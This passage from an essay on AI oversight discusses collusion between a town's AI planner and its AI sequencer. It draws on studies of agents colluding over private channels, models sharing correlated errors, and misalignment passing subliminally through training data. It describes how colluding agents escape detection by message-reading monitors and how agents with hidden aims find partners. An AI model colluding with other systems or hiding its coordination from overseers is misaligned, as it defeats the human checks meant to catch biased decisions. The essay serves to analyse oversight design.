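Drexler also suggests rerunning an AI system from a saved state with different inputs. A town could run its sequencer on hundreds of altered lists this way and look for orders that it can't explain. A sequencer that couldn't tell these tests from the real decision would risk detection each time it favoured the planner.

### Several planners

Whether adding planners helps depends on whether one refusal is still enough to prevent collusion. Suppose there are five planners, each with an independent 10% chance of agreeing to collude with the sequencer. If the sequencer can adopt the order of any planner that agrees, the chance of collusion is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single planner.

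Now suppose that any planner can object to the proposed order, and that an objection sends the decision to a lottery. Collusion would then require all five to take part, and the chance of this is 1 in 100,000. The systems and their inclinations are the same in both cases, so Drexler's condition about refusals seems more important than his condition about numbers.

One of Drexler's readers cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, to note that dictators keep their inner circles small because it is harder to stop a rebel in a larger circle from gathering enough support for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that developers can deliberately make AI systems diverse. Both observations can hold, because a coup needs only enough members to succeed, while a secret plan to put tutors first needs everyone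 who could object to stay silent.

If planners have a right to object, one that aims for smaller classes will object to any order that starts with tutors, whatever its merits. The town would then lose the benefit of a well-chosen order. But at worst, false objections leave the order to a lottery, which gives no planner any influence over it.

The other conditions improve less. Planners from different developers may be more diverse than one planner and its sequencer, but there are more lines of communication to watch, since five planners and a sequencer make fifteen pairs. The decisions are as repetitive and visible as before. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is also right only if whether each planner would join is independent of whether the others would, which is doubtful if they learned from similar data.

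### Agents with a private channel

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they can collude. In *COLOSSEUM* (February 2026), Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues gave teams of AI agents a shared job, such as moving patients through a hospital, dividing up software tasks or scheduling meetings. The agents discussed the job and then each chose what to do.

Every result had a numerical score, so the researchers could calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have scored by acting differently while the others acted the same. Two agents had an advantage if their average regret was lower than that of the rest of the team. A separate language model also read the conversations and rated signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

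In the main experiment, two agents got a private channel. The researchers compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one:

| Instructions to the two agents | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose conversation rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with the whole team | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's own reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

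Nakamura and colleagues call it "unprompted collusion" when agents with ordinary cooperative instructions start to favour their own pair. The count of 11 models out of 19 is weak evidence for it. If the private channel made no difference and each pair's advantage rose or fell by chance, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. At least 15 would rise only about 1% of the time, so the result for agents told to favour themselves is much more convincing.

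There may also be an innocent explanation. As Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, the private channel gave the pair more opportunity to communicate as well as secrecy, and two agents that talk more may coordinate better. In their example of an unprompted exchange, one agent claims a task that suits it and proposes that the two avoid duplicating work, which most workplaces would welcome.

Agents' conversations were a poor guide to their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions. In the unprompted condition, far fewer models had suspicious conversations than gained an advantage. A town that relied on reading its planner and sequencer's messages could therefore wrongly suspect some pairs of collusion and miss it in others.

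The hospital experiments are the most relevant to a sequencer, because one agent there controlled the shared supplies. Groups that included this agent could follow an instruction to benefit themselves without harming the overall result. On a scale from 0 to 1, their regret was 0.02 to 0.08, while regret across the whole system stayed at its normal level of 0.04 to 0.09. Groups without the agent that tried the same thing had regret of 0.20 to 0.32. A sequencer likewise controls something that every proposal needs. If it colluded with the planner, the reforms might all still work well, and a town that checked only whether they worked would not notice the collusion.

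In the software task, some colluding pairs tried to influence colleagues by claiming authority or trading favours. With some models and communication networks, this more than doubled the pair's regret, because both members went after the same attractive task. A superhuman planner would presumably not make that mistake.

Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and verifying claims before agents acted on them each significantly reduced collusion. They also found that when each colluder spread a different false claim, the claims often failed to take hold in networks where agents could quickly check with one another. This complicates Drexler's advice to limit communication, since the links that let systems collude can also let honest ones check claims with one another. A town could let planners read one another's public submissions but give them no private channel.

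Several features of these experiments limit how well their results apply to a planner and sequencer. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, which should make collusion easier. But each agent acted only once per job, so the experiments could not show the turn-taking that repeated decisions allow, and none of the agents was superhuman.

A town would be unwise to assume that its planner and sequencer cannot communicate just because nobody has given them a channel. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents with a hidden aim found partners in an open discussion without knowing beforehand who shared that aim. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

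### The same mistakes without any contact

A planner and a sequencer that never communicate can still make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time.

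Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Buying the sequencer from another company may therefore do less to prevent shared errors than one would hope, particularly if the town wants a capable one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. A sequencer might then rate the planner's reasoning highly because it would have reasoned the same way.

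A town choosing a sequencer faces a tradeoff, because one strong enough to follow the planner's reasoning is also more likely to share the planner's blind spots.

Shared errors also reduce the benefit of a panel. Suppose that each of five sequencers has an even chance of wrongly judging tutors to be a harmless first step, and that the town starts with tutors only if all five agree. If their errors are independent, this happens 3% of the time. Now suppose that each sequencer is still wrong half the time overall, but that something in their common training misleads all five at once in 30% of cases and they err independently in the rest. The town then starts with tutors 30% of the time, and adding another five sequencers would hardly change this.

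Leaderboard questions have right answers, but the best order for a set of reforms depends partly on what people value. Models may give similar answers to open-ended questions too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers described time as a river, and most of the rest described it as a weaver. If models from different companies default to the same conventional starting point for reform, a panel of them could be unanimous for that reason alone.

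A shared habit can work against the planner. If every sequencer tends to start with smaller classes, a planner that wants closure does worse than it would under a lottery. But the planner writes the list and may know the habit, because it has the same one. It could leave smaller classes out or redesign the tutors to look like the conventional first step. Similar systems can also predict one another more easily, and Yudkowsky expects cooperation to depend on such prediction, so shared errors may make collusion easier.

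Nobody seems to have measured how often models from different developers put the same social changes in the same order. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving each model the same list of reforms, shuffling the list many times to remove the effect of position, and comparing how often the models agree with how often they would agree by chance. The result would give a town some idea of how many separate opinions its panel contained, though it would not show which order was best.

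### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often train one model on text that another has produced, and this can transmit more than the visible content. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", which started from the same base model, on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data contained nothing about owls.

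Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. When the teacher model had become misaligned through training on insecure computer code, students that learned from its numbers sometimes gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. So a town could not rely on inspecting the training data to find out whether a sequencer had picked up the planner's leanings.

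The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If the two start from the same parameters, a sufficiently small training step in which the student imitates any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The proof does not apply when the starting parameters differ.

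This gives "independently trained" a more exact meaning. If a developer trains the planner and the sequencer differently but from the same base model, and the sequencer's data include the planner's output, the sequencer may acquire the planner's leaning towards closure without anyone intending it. Using a different base model seems to block this route, but the sequencer can still learn in the ordinary way from what the planner's text openly recommends. If the planner has written thousands of persuasive reports that begin with tutors, a later sequencer trained on them may treat tutors as the obvious place to start, whatever its base model.

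A town could ask developers which base model each system came from and which models produced its training data. A developer should be able to answer the first question, but the second is harder because much of a model's training text comes from the web, where people often do not say whether an AI system wrote it.
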